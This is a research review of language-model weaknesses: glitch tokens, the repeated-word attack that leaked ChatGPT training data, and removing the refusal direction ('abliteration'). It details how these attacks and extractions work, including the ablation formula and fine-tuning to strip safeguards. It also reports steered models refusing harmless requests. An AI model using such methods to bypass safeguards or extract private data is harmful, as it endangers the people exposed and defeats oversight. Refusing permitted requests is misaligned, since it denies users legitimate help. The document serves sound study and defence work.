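The tokenizer's origin explains much of the variation. GPT-NeoX's developers trained its tokenizer and the model on the same dataset. GPT-J's developers used GPT-2's tokenizer but trained the model on different text. GPT-J has three times as many confirmed tokens as GPT-2 XL, and "SolidGoldMagikarp" is among the confirmed tokens in GPT-J but not in GPT-2. Qwen's developers started with a large OpenAI tokenizer and added tens of thousands of entries.

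Land and Bartolo tested how much looking at the weights helps on OLMo v1.7, whose developers published its training data. The indicators computed from the weights closely tracked how often each token occurred in that data. Running the prompts on all 49,575 eligible tokens confirmed 191 bad ones, while running them on only the 993 most suspicious confirmed 175. Using the weights therefore cut the work about fiftyfold and missed about 8% of the bad tokens. This saving is not decisive for an attacker, because a program can try all of the roughly 50,000 strings even with access only to the model's answers.

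### From open models to closed ones

Land and Bartolo could also test OpenAI models whose weights they could not see. OpenAI publishes its tokenizers, and several open-weight models use the one from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the open models could be used to list tokens likely to cause problems. Every OpenAI model older than GPT-4o mishandled many of these tokens. Some models made up a different string and then could not distinguish it from the original, while others repeated themselves. GPT-4o has a new, larger tokenizer, and a similar analysis found problem tokens there too, including one that apparently made the model end its answer.

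Land and Bartolo had only an approximate tokenizer for Anthropic's Claude 2.1. They searched it for long entries contained in even longer ones, which are likely to be leftover fragments, and confirmed that some of these caused problems. None of them worked on the Claude 3 models, which seem to use a different tokenizer. When problem tokens do transfer between models, the transfer is easier to explain than most, because the models share a list of strings and an attacker doesn't need a theory of how their circuits compare. It stops working as soon as a developer changes the list.

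### What glitch tokens can do, and a repair from outside

Most of the known harm is unreliability. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "fortawesome", the name of a collection of icons. A model described the icons correctly when the name had a space in the middle, but described a game about building forts when it didn't. A misreading like this matters more when the string is a product name or a piece of code that an automated system passes to its next step.

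When Tang and colleagues inserted glitch tokens into 1,000 harmful requests for each model they tested, the models answered unsafely 23.4% of the time. When they kept the text the same but split the glitch strings into ordinary tokens, the rate fell to 6.1%. Only the tokenization changed, so the glitch tokens must account for most of the unsafe answers. The comparison does not show how often the models would have answered unsafely without the strings, so it does not measure how much an attacker gains by adding them.

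Tang and colleagues studied ten open-weight models, including Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4, and classed an average of 14.88% of each model's vocabulary as glitch tokens. They tested every token and counted it as a glitch if the model failed to repeat it, spell it or count its characters, so their figure includes many strings that models handle well in ordinary use. Land and Bartolo set a much stricter test for glitch tokens, so the figure does not show that the problem has grown since 2024.

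Deleting glitch tokens from the vocabulary can cause more failures than it fixes, because normal tokens may be built from them. In Qwen3.8-27B, "rastructure" is a glitch token, but the tokenizer also uses it to build "Infrastructure", so deleting the merge that forms it breaks the longer word as well. When Tang and colleagues deleted the last merge that forms each glitch token, they fixed 41% of the glitch tokens, but so many normal tokens stopped working that the overall share of failures rose from 11.86% to 12.74%.

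GlitchPatch works around glitch tokens without changing the vocabulary. For each one, it searches in advance for a sequence of ordinary tokens that spells the same string and that the model handles well, then substitutes that sequence whenever the glitch token appears. This fixed 85.1% of glitch tokens on average. Three earlier methods that work on the model's internals fixed fewer. Correcting activations fixed 24.6%, editing embeddings fixed 58.4%, and adding a small trained component fixed 70.7%. Whenever the developer changes the model, GlitchPatch has to build a new list of replacements, which took at most about two hours on eight graphics processors.

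Looking at the embeddings was therefore most useful at the start, when nobody had a reason to type "SolidGoldMagikarp" into a chatbot. Now that people know what to look for, methods that use only a model's answers can find and repair these tokens.

### A repeated word and leaked training data

Discovering the second flaw did not require access to a model's weights. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) were measuring how much training text a language model would reproduce. They prompted models with random snippets of Wikipedia and searched the output for runs of at least 50 tokens that appeared verbatim in nine terabytes of public web text.

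When given the Wikipedia snippets, ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, rarely produced memorised text. Such text made up only 0.02% of its output tokens, compared with at least 0.85% for a related model that OpenAI had not trained to hold conversations. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever, it wrote the word several hundred times, then switched to unrelated text. Most of this was nonsense, but some was copied verbatim from web pages, poems, code or research papers. ChatGPT produced memorised text about 150 times as often with this prompt as with the Wikipedia snippets.

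Nasr and colleagues extracted over 10,000 distinct passages for $200. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the work, reports 27,171 for the same amount. The longest passage was over 4,000 characters. In the 2023 analysis, 16.9% of 15,000 outputs contained memorised personal information, such as phone numbers, addresses or birthdays.

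This was a more serious harm than a misread product name, but an attacker could not choose whose details came out. The researchers also identified leaked text by finding it in public datasets, so the leaks they confirmed were already somewhere on the web. The attack proved that training ChatGPT to behave as an assistant had hidden its memorised text without removing it. Nasr and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT was the least private model in the study, although the standard test had made it look like the most private.

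The researchers told OpenAI on 30 August 2023, seven weeks after the discovery, and then waited 90 days before publishing. Other people had noticed in early August that repetition made the model produce rambling text, but they did not realise that some of it was training data.

Experiments that did not examine the model's internals also gave clues to the cause. Only single-token words worked. In the sibling model, whose output probabilities OpenAI made available, the chance of repeating such a word once more fell from 90% to below 0.1% after about 250 repetitions. For words of two or three tokens, it stayed above 99% after several thousand repetitions. The most effective word produced training data over 164 times as often as the least effective one.

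Nasr and colleagues guessed that a repeated word resembles the special marker that separates documents during training. A model learns to ignore everything before that marker. As a first check, they compared query vectors in the last layer of LLaMA 7B, an open-weight model. As a word repeated, its query vector came to resemble that of the marker for the beginning of a text. This was a correlation, and they left it to others to explain the mechanism.

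### Attention sinks

Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, worked out such a mechanism. It depends on the attention sink, a token that absorbs attention without contributing much information. An attention head's weights add up to one, so its attention has to go somewhere even when no token is useful. In many models it goes to the first token, and earlier research had found that models need this to write fluently.

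According to Yona and colleagues, the model creates the sink in stages. The first attention layer marks the first token. One or two neurons in an early MLP layer then respond to the mark by adding a very large vector to that token's residual stream. This vector causes many heads in later layers to attend to the token.

The effect therefore depends on how the first layer recognises the first token. In LLaMA-2, that layer's heads tend to attend to any token other than the one they are updating. The first token has no others before it, so it can attend only to itself, and the head's output is just its own value vector, *v*. Later layers can distinguish this output from the usual mixture of other tokens' values.

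A long run of one word produces nearly the same output. Suppose the run follows a few other tokens, and a head updating the last copy puts total weight *w* on those others, whose weighted average value is *a*. Every copy has the same value *v* at this layer, because the model applies position information only to queries and keys. The output is therefore

wa + (1 − w)v

and as *w* falls towards zero, this approaches *v*, exactly what a first token would give. To see why it takes so many copies, imagine ten other tokens, each of which gets 55 times the weight of a single copy. With ten copies, *w* is 550/560, or 98%, and nothing unusual happens. With 1,000 copies it is 35%, and with 10,000 it is 5%. Yona and colleagues prove the general result for a whole transformer: as the repetitions increase, the representation of the last copy converges to that of the word standing alone.

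So the first layer marks each copy as if it were the first token in the text, and the same neurons turn the copies into attention sinks. This would also help explain why longer words did not work on ChatGPT, since a word made of two different tokens gives the attention heads two different values to average.

### The evidence for the mechanism

The theorem covers infinitely many repetitions, but Yona and colleagues measured the effect at realistic lengths. In LLaMA-2, after 500 repetitions of words such as "cat" or "dog", the output of the first attention layer was already close to its output for the word alone. The repeated tokens' residual vectors grew to about the length of the first token's, and in the middle layers the repeated tokens received a similar amount of attention to the first token.

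The researchers tested whether the suspected neurons caused the very large vectors by ablating them (setting the neurons to zero). The vectors shrank, both at the start of the text and at the repeated words. This worked in LLaMA-1, LLaMA-2, Llama 3 and a Mistral model, although the number of repetitions needed to produce a sink ranged from about 450 to 4,000. The researchers also used their explanation to predict other inputs that would set off the same fault, and found some.

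This explanation is incomplete. Some words never produced attention sinks in LLaMA-2, however often they were repeated, and the details of how its first layer recognises the first token did not carry over to the other models. Nobody outside OpenAI could check whether ChatGPT worked the same way.

The largest gap in the attention-sink explanation is that it covers why a model stops repeating a word but not why it then recites its training data, which Yona and colleagues acknowledge they do not know. Their example of a leak, from the open-weight model Pythia, is a paragraph about 3D printing that paraphrases a website in the training data, and a model could write such a paragraph without having memorised anything. In the 2025 paper, Nasr and colleagues found that all twelve open-weight models they tested diverged under repetition but almost never produced memorised text. LLaMA 65B produced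 it in fewer than 0.14% of cases. Divergence alone therefore cannot explain why ChatGPT leaked so much. Nasr and colleagues had speculated in 2023 that OpenAI trained it on the same text many times, which is known to increase memorisation.

### Repairing the model

If one neuron turns repeated words into sinks, controlling that neuron should prevent this. Yona and colleagues built a repair that records the neuron's value at the prompt's second token, where there is normally no sink, and sets the neuron to that value at every later token, including those the model writes. The first token keeps its sink, so the model should stay fluent.

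In the examples from Yona and colleagues, LLaMA-1 switched to other text before the repair and kept repeating the word after it. They then ran three repaired models on five standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. Scores changed by between −1.83 and +0.97 percentage points, which they call negligible. That is fair for the two LLaMA models, whose changes went in both directions. The Mistral model scored slightly worse on all five tests, by 0.48 to 1.11 points, so the repair may harm its performance a little. They did not measure how often the repaired models still diverged over a large set of prompts, or whether the repair reduced leaks. They say that it does not remove transformers' basic weakness to repeated tokens.

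A filter that rejects long repetitions would be simpler, but it would treat only the symptom. Interpretability's main contribution was to show why. It played no part in discovering the flaw, and OpenAI did not wait for it before working on mitigation. The 2023 paper already thanks the company for working with the researchers on this. The 2025 paper states that the original attack "has been patched" but that the general problem of divergence remains.

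### Tests on later models

GPT-4 resisted the repeated-word attack from the start, but Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro stopped repeating the word and wrote other text in 44% of 3,750 attempts. The attack still recovered little training data for its $113 cost. Only 0.35% of the tokens in that other text were memorised, and they came from just 23 documents.

A different attack in the 2025 paper worked much better without using knowledge of the models' internals. Nasr and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which lets customers train a model further on their own examples, to undo the models' chatbot behaviour. Afterwards, 23.7% of GPT-3.5's answers and 20.5% of GPT-4's contained memorised text. The researchers expected this attack to be harder to fix because OpenAI sells fine-tuning to customers.

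*Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash still diverged when a request for endless repetition got past the input filter, while GPT-5-mini kept repeating the word. The experiment did not try to extract training data, which the paper describes as prohibitively expensive by this method. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), which tested commercial models in August and September 2025, found that extraction of copyrighted training text by other methods remained a risk despite the providers' safeguards, although GPT-4.1 took far more attempts than the others and eventually refused to continue.

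The evidence for glitch tokens in the newest closed models is thinner. Tang and colleagues write that the problem persists in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, but they rely on a user's bug report for GPT-6 and a forum post for Claude Opus 5. In the post, *Opus 5 Glitch Text* by Hruss, a short, unfinished request in ordinary words, with no rare token, made Claude Opus 5 write what looked like the rest of a user's message, as a model without chat training might. This resembles ChatGPT's lapse under repetition more than it resembles a glitch token. Some commenters reported that the request had stopped working on Anthropic's website, while others could still reproduce the effect through the API. One suggested that the model had mistaken whose turn it was to speak, and another compared the effect to a marker between training documents, but neither could check without the model's weights.

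## The direction that controls refusal in open-weight chat models

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, so anyone who studies refusal knows what to look for and can easily collect examples. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) reported that in each of 13 open-weight chat models, one direction in the residual stream controlled whether the model refused. With that direction removed, the models answered many harmful requests they would normally refuse, and otherwise worked almost as before. This jailbreak came from studying activations, and using it requires access to the model's internals. By contrast, people found the repeated-word attack by typing prompts, and could have found glitch tokens the same way.

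### Finding the direction

The models came from five families (Alibaba's Qwen, 01.AI's Yi, Google's Gemma, and Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3) and had between 1.8 billion and 72 billion parameters. Arditi and colleagues ran each model on a set of harmful instructions and a set of harmless ones, and recorded its activations just before it began to reply. They averaged the activations over each set and subtracted:

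r = μ − ν

Here μ is the average activation for harmful instructions and ν is the average for harmless ones. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, μ is (5, 5) and ν is (2, 1). Then r = μ − ν = (3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing r by 5 gives the direction of length one, r̂ = (0.6, 0.8).

Ablating this direction turns an activation *x* into

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

For x = (5, 5), the dot product is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7, and (5, 5) − 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). The harmless average gives the same result, since (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). The two averages become identical because they differ only along r̂. In a real model, the other several thousand dimensions keep their values.

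The subtraction gives a different candidate direction for each layer and token position. For each model, the researchers tested the candidates on a separate set of instructions and kept the one that did best. Removing it had to stop refusals, adding it had to cause them, and the model had to behave normally otherwise. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025), removing the chosen direction from Llama-3.1-8B cut its refusal rate to 2%, while removing other candidates harmed the model's abilities and did not fully stop refusals.

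### Is the direction necessary, and is it enough?

Removing r̂ tests whether the direction is necessary for refusal, and adding r tests whether it is sufficient. A direction can pass one test and fail the other. If a model had a second refusal mechanism, it would still refuse without r̂, though adding r might also make it refuse. If refusal required two signals at once, removing either would prevent it, but adding only one would not cause it.

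Arditi and colleagues removed r̂ at every layer and every token, so later layers could not add it back. In GPT-2 small, by contrast, other heads took over when researchers removed the Name Mover Heads. Before r̂ was removed, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a standard test set. Afterwards, they refused far fewer and gave unsafe answers.

For the opposite test, the researchers added r at one layer while the models responded to 100 harmless instructions. In the two-number example, this moves the harmless average, (2, 1), to the harmful average, (5, 5). The models began to refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B refused to list the physical benefits of yoga and wrote that yoga could be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

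To count refusals, the researchers searched the replies for phrases such as "I'm sorry". They also used Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, to classify each reply as safe or unsafe, because a reply without such a phrase can still be harmless. For example, when they prompted an altered Llama-3 70B for proof that the Earth is flat, the reply began with an offer to help and then explained that the Earth is round.

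Anyone who has the weights can make the removal permanent by editing them, and people now distribute models altered in this way.

### Comparison with other jailbreaks

HarmBench, another standard test, includes 159 harmful requests and a classifier that judges whether an attack has succeeded. Arditi and colleagues used it to compare removing the direction with existing jailbreaks on six models. Several of these jailbreaks use GCG, an automatic search that uses gradients to find an adversarial suffix, a string appended to the request. The table gives success rates in percent. Except in the third column, all the attacks ran with the model's default system prompt, the standing instructions placed before the conversation.

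| Model | Direction removed | Direction removed, no system prompt | One GCG suffix for all requests | A new GCG suffix for each request | PAIR (black-box) | Human-written templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 22.6 | 79.9 | 20.0 | 34.5 | 7.5 | 0.1 |
| Llama-2 13B | 6.9 | 61.0 | 8.7 | 28.0 | 15.0 | 0.6 |
| Llama-2 70B | 4.4 | 62.9 | 5.5 | 36.0 | 7.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2 | 74.8 | 73.3 | 79.5 | 58.0 | 28.4 |
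| Qwen 14B | 84.3 | 74.8 | 75.5 | 83.5 | 51.5 | 31.5 |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0 | 79.2 | – | – | 54.5 | 42.2 |

On the two smaller Qwen models, removing one direction worked about as well as searching for a new suffix for every request. On the Llama 2 models with their system prompt, the per-request search worked much better than removing the direction. On the two larger of those Llama 2 models, even one suffix shared across all requests worked slightly better.

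The Llama 2 results are hard to reconcile with the claim that a single direction controls refusal. With r̂ removed, Llama-2 7B gave a harmful answer to four fifths of the requests without the system prompt, but to fewer than a quarter with it. If r̂ were the model's only means of refusing, the system prompt should have made no difference, so something other than r̂ must have prevented harmful answers when the prompt was present.

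Llama 2's default system prompt contains long instructions to avoid harmful content, while Qwen's only contains an instruction to be a helpful assistant. The researchers suspected that this difference explained the gap, so they gave Llama 2's prompt to the altered Qwen models. The success rate fell only from 79.2% to 75.5% on the 7B model and from 84.3% to 78.0% on the 14B model. Across 12 different system prompts, the success rate averaged 30.0% on Llama-2 7B, with a standard deviation of 23.3 points, and 76.7% on Qwen 7B, with a standard deviation of 5.9 points. System prompts seem to affect Llama 2 more strongly in general.

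An attacker who has the weights can leave out the system prompt, so the third column is the relevant one for them. But comparing its 79.9% with GCG's 34.5% would be unfair, because the rival attacks ran only with the system prompt.

The table also omits the most important alternative, which is to train the model further on harmful examples. Anyone who can edit a model's weights can do this, and researchers already knew that it removes refusals. Arditi and colleagues did not compare the two methods on the same requests. They argue that theirs is simpler because it needs neither harmful answers to train on nor gradients, and they put the computing cost for a 70-billion-parameter model at less than $5. They judge that their method makes attacks slightly easier but does not substantially change the risk of releasing a model's weights.

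### Effects on the model's other abilities

Removing the direction did little damage to most abilities. Llama-3 70B scored 79.8% instead of 79.9% on MMLU, which tests knowledge of many academic subjects, and 90.8% instead of 91.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Across the 13 models and five tests, scores fell by less than 1% on average. Qwen 7B had the largest drop, from 48.1% to 41.8% on GSM8K.

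On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, however, all 13 models did worse, by 1.0 to 5.9 points. Many of its questions concern conspiracy theories and stereotypes, where answering correctly is closely related to declining to go along with the question. When asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the original Llama-3 8B replied that there was no conclusive evidence that they are. The altered version called the question "eternal" and suggested reasons for a cover-up. So r̂, or at least the researchers' version of it, affects more than the decision to refuse. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used a different method to find directions that lowered TruthfulQA scores by 40% less on average.

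### What an adversarial suffix does to the direction

Adversarial suffixes usually look like gibberish, and GCG finds them without anyone understanding why they work. Arditi and colleagues used the refusal direction to study one such suffix in Qwen 1.8B. They took 128 harmful requests that the model refused and ran each one unchanged, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. They measured how closely the final token's activation aligned with the refusal direction, r̂.

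The activation pointed strongly along r̂ for the unchanged requests and for those with a random suffix. With the adversarial suffix, its component along r̂ dropped to about its level for harmless requests. The eight attention heads that contributed most to this component normally attended to the harmful instruction. When the adversarial suffix was present, they attended to the suffix instead and contributed much less along r̂.

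This links a text-only attack to the same signal that the researchers had removed by hand. But the analysis covers only one suffix, which the search had already found, in one small model. It explains the attack by identifying which attention heads attend less to the instruction, but it doesn't provide another suffix that works.

### More than one direction

The two tests of r̂ do not show that it is the only direction that controls refusal. Suppose a model refuses whenever two separate signals add up to more than 5. A harmful request that produces 3 of each gives a total of 6, so the model refuses. Removing either signal leaves 3 and stops the refusal. If a harmless request produces neither signal, adding 6 of either would cause a refusal, so both signals pass both tests.

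Wollschläger and colleagues looked for such alternatives in Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of up to 14 billion parameters. Instead of subtracting averages, they started from a random direction and adjusted it step by step, using gradients, until it passed both tests and left answers to harmless requests unchanged. They then extended the search from single directions to cones. A cone contains every combination

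λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ

in which the vectors *b* are at right angles and no λ is negative (leaving out the case where all are zero). With b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), for example, the cone is the upper right quarter of the plane, which includes (0.6, 0.8).

Researchers found cones of refusal directions with up to five dimensions in every model they tested, and sampled 256 directions from each cone to check that removing them weakened refusal. The least effective directions in a cone had less effect as its dimension grew, particularly in small models, so the maximum dimension depends partly on how weak an effect one accepts.

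The directions in a cone might still all reflect a single mechanism. Even directions at right angles can depend on each other, because removing one in an early layer changes how strongly the other appears in later layers. Wollschläger and colleagues found such dependence, so they searched for directions where removing one does not change how strongly any other appears at any layer. They found several, each usually less effective than the one before. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these directions together stopped more refusals, and removing four or more stopped more than removing the direction from the averages did.

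Arditi and colleagues had described their work as an existence proof, and that claim still holds. Each of these models has a direction whose removal largely disables refusal, but it also has others, and some of them seem to act through separate mechanisms.

### Harmfulness and refusal

Arditi and colleagues left open what r̂ represents, but noted that it might be "harm" or "danger". Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that harmfulness has its own direction.

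Researchers compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction and the last token before the reply. The informative cases were harmful requests that the model had answered and harmless requests that it had refused. At the end of the instruction, the answered harmful requests resembled other harmful requests, but just before the reply they resembled harmless requests that the model had answered. The refused harmless requests resembled other harmless requests at the end of the instruction and refused harmful requests just before the reply. So activations at the first position mostly reflect whether the request is harmful, and those at the second mostly reflect whether the model is about to refuse. In Llama 2, the directions from the two positions have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, which means they are almost at right angles.

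Adding either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone cannot distinguish them. Zhao and colleagues therefore followed each request with a question about whether the request could cause harm, which the model was to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For a request about baking a cake, the model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction left it unchanged. For a request about making a bomb, adding the refusal direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No". That answer is wrong, but it makes sense if the refusal direction mainly pushes the model towards words of refusal.

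Distinguishing harmfulness from refusal could also settle a disagreement about adversarial suffixes. Arditi and colleagues found that a suffix suppressed the refusal direction, but they mention an earlier study in which suffixes hardly changed a model's representation of harmfulness. Both findings can be true if the two studies measured different signals. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that, for some jailbreak prompts, the refusal signal is weak while the harmfulness signal remains strong.

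The original claim still holds for the model's response, since removing r̂ changes whether the model refuses. But removing it often doesn't erase the model's internal indication that the request is harmful, which defenders can use. Zhao and colleagues built a detector, Latent Guard, that classifies requests by this indication. On jailbreaks that use persuasion, it correctly classified 75% of the prompts given to Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to classify harmful requests. Another defence, *HARC* (2026), trains the model to link the harmfulness and refusal directions.

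### Different kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests that are not dangerous, for instance because they may lack the ability to help, need more information, or have no body. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) used three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories, including hate speech, unqualified professional advice, incomplete questions and requests that treat the model as a person.

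The directions were different. In Gemma-2-9B, pairs typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and some were close to right angles. The directions for safety refusals grouped together, separate from those for refusals about missing abilities or information. But adding almost any of the directions had nearly the same effect. With any one of the 11 added, Gemma refused 92% to 100% of harmful requests and 93% to 100% of harmless ones. The direction for incomplete questions had a weaker effect in the other two models.

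The directions differed more in how they made the model refuse than in how often. Those from requests that treat the model as a person made it stress that it was not human, and those from incomplete questions made it briefly express confusion. The categories of request shared a core of sparse autoencoder features, which may explain the similar refusal rates, and each also had some features of its own, which may explain the differences in wording.

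Removing directions gave less consistent results. When Joad and colleagues removed a direction derived from safety refusals, Qwen stopped refusing 12.5% of the harmful requests it had previously refused, Llama 14.1% and Gemma 1.8%. With a direction derived from a mixture of all 11 categories, the figures were 87.1%, 69.5% and 81.1%. Joad and colleagues conclude that the categories share a large common component that no single category captures well.

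The low figures are surprising given what Arditi and colleagues achieved using only safety requests. They also seem to conflict with the paper's text, according to which removing the safety direction made safety refusals collapse and left refusal rates of roughly 30% to 50% for the other kinds. Part of the gap may come from how the researchers selected each direction, since a poorly chosen candidate can fail badly. The experiment still supports a shared control over refusal, but it is weak evidence that a safety direction alone can do little.

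A model that stops refusing does not necessarily comply. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026), removing one set of components from Gemma-2-9B reduced outright refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 75%. Another 15% of replies changed the subject or softened the request, and the remaining 10% did none of these. A test that searches for "I cannot" would count both of these groups, 25% of replies, as successful attacks.

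### The neurons that write the signal

Every layer adds to the residual stream, so a researcher can calculate how much each neuron contributes to the refusal direction, r̂. If r̂ is (0.6, 0.8), a neuron that adds the vector (3, 4) contributes 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 along it, while one that adds (4, −3) contributes nothing. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) defines safety neurons by this contribution and uses them to strengthen refusal. It also explains that MLP neurons cannot be the whole mechanism because each works on one token at a time. Attention heads have to bring in information about which words in the request are harmful.

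Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for the neurons whose activity changed most when they trained three models of about 7 billion parameters to be safe. They copied the activity of about 20,000 of these neurons, 3 to 6% of each model's neurons, from the safety-trained version into the version without that training. This reproduced over 90% of the improvement in safety, while copying the activity of the same number of random neurons had no such effect.

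Disabling refusal seems to take fewer neurons than installing it. In *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026) switched off the 0.1% of neurons that best separated harmful from harmless requests in eight chat models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Refusals fell from 87% to 2% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 78% to 8% in Qwen2.5-72B, but only from 90% to 58% in Qwen2.5-3B. The changes were smaller when the answers were graded on their content, with scores for compliance with harmful requests rising by an average of 31% in the Qwen models and only 6% in the Llama models. Evidently, the models often stopped refusing without giving useful answers.

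Herring and colleagues also examined the base models, which have not had chat training. They found neurons in similar places that distinguished harmful from harmless requests, but changing them mostly changed what the text was about. They conclude that chat training turns an existing ability to tell the requests apart into a switch for refusal. The largest base model fits this less well, since it already refused 35.4% of the requests, and switching off these neurons lowered that to 21.2%.

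Two other studies from 2026 seem to contradict each other. In *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment in Large Language Models*, Kazemi, Chegini and Safi report that suppressing one suitable neuron is enough to bypass refusal in seven models from two families, the largest with 70 billion parameters. In *Perturbation Probing*, Liu, Li and Wu switched off about 50 neurons. This changed the format of 80% of replies to 520 harmful requests, but only three replies complied, all with disclaimers. They conclude that these neurons control how a refusal is worded, not whether the model refuses.

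The studies chose their neurons differently, which probably explains some of this, but model families also differ. Liu and colleagues measured the gap between the scores a model gives to opening words of refusal and of agreement. Removing the neurons they had identified cut this gap by 61% in a Qwen model and had no effect in a Gemma model. These experiments don't establish a general number of "refusal neurons". They are compatible with a refusal direction, since many neurons and attention heads can write to the same direction, and in some models a few of them appear to write enough of the signal to matter individually.

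### Attackers who can only send text

An attacker who can only send text to a model needs text that has the same effect as removing r̂, and anyone with a copy of the model can search for it. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for suffixes that suppressed one of their independent directions. These suffixes jailbroke the model 36% of the time, about as often as removing the direction itself. Researchers also reported in 2025 that prompts optimised against internal representations succeeded 80 to 95% of the time on small open-weight models.

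These results partly connect changing a model's activations with writing a prompt. An automatic search can use knowledge of the model's internals to set its target, and it produces ordinary text. But the search needs the weights, and someone who has the weights can remove refusal directly with less effort. The text therefore adds little for someone attacking the open model, unless the same model also runs on a service that they cannot modify.

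*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) measured how well jailbreaks transferred across all 380 ordered pairs of 20 open-weight models, which had between 500 million and 70 billion parameters. Jailbreaks transferred better between models that represented ordinary requests more similarly, and no pair with very similar representations had low transfer. Strong jailbreaks also transferred between some dissimilar pairs. The finding is a correlation, and models from the same family also share training data and methods, which could explain some of the transfer. For closed models, *JailBound* (2026) reports that attacks developed on an open 14-billion-parameter Qwen model transferred least to systems from Anthropic and OpenAI. Its transfer rates do not show whether similar refusal mechanisms play any part.

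In other cases, people found a weakness through testing, and the refusal direction explained it later. Testers already knew that safety training works less well outside English. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* found that the same direction works across languages, so the weakness isn't caused by the direction being missing. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) studied three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in 18 languages. In most of the languages, a probe could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, but where the models failed to refuse, the signal along the refusal direction was often too weak. This finding gives an attacker little, since testing already shows which requests get through. A developer learns that the model already has much of the information it needs, and that the connection between that information and refusal needs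 work.

### Larger, newer and closed models

The evidence that one direction can disable refusal is strongest for chat models like those Arditi and colleagues tested, which date from 2024 or earlier and answer immediately. Size alone does not seem to prevent this, since their largest model had 72 billion parameters and the experiments on neurons reached a similar size in newer models. The evidence for cones covers models only up to 14 billion parameters. Joad and colleagues make no claim about models much larger than the three they studied, and suggest that models with 70 billion parameters or more may have richer or more redundant circuits.

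*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a counterexample in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers. The researchers tested several directions on varied requests that they had not used to find those directions. Removing a direction taken from the end of the prompt turned only 4% of refusals into coherent answers, and removing one taken from the last token of the reasoning turned none. Removing a third, averaged over the whole reasoning, eliminated 88% of refusals, but only because the model's output became incoherent. The paper concludes that refusal in this model is spread over many contributions. The simple method from 2024 therefore can't be assumed to work on every open-weight model released since. GPT-OSS-20B's refusals are still not secure, because an attacker with the weights could change several parts of the model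 or train it further.

Only the companies that own closed models can look for a refusal direction in them and remove it in tests. An outsider who tries a text developed on an open model learns only whether it works. A failure would not show that the closed model lacks a similar refusal direction, because a separate filter may have blocked the request.

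## Open-weight models distributed with refusal removed

After researchers discovered that one direction can disable refusal, people who share models online soon turned the finding into a routine edit of the weights. They called it "abliteration", a blend of "ablation" and "obliteration". Tutorials and automated tools followed, so people can now remove refusal without understanding a model's internals, or download a copy that somebody else has already altered.

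### Counting the altered models

The available counts cover Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. In May 2026, NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reported over 6,000 abliterated models there, up from about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models ...* (2026) reports more than 6,500 models in July tagged as uncensored under any of several labels. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports over 9,000 in November with "abliterated" in their names. NPR's tenfold increase is a better guide to growth than the change between July and November, because those two counts cover different sets of models.

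The number of distinct models is probably smaller, since people repackage the same altered model for different hardware. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) cites an audit, *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025), which found over 8,600 models with modified safety behaviour under 1,300 account names. More than half were in a format suited to home computers, and their recorded downloads ran to tens of millions. The audit appeared nine months before Stokel-Walker's July date but has the higher total, so the totals clearly depend on what people count. Downloads are a sign of interest, not a record of what people do with a model on their own machines.

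### Platform policy and a paid service

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. As Stokel-Walker notes, an abliterated model does not clearly break this rule, because removing a model's safeguards is not the same as designing it for attacks. In early October 2026 the company took down an altered version of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese laboratory Z.ai. The altered version's name advertised it for offensive cyber operations. The company left up a second altered GLM-5.3 from the same uploader, which users can download only after accepting conditions, and models from other uploaders that advertise the same purpose. It did not answer questions about why it had removed only one, and its choices don't suggest a consistent rule.

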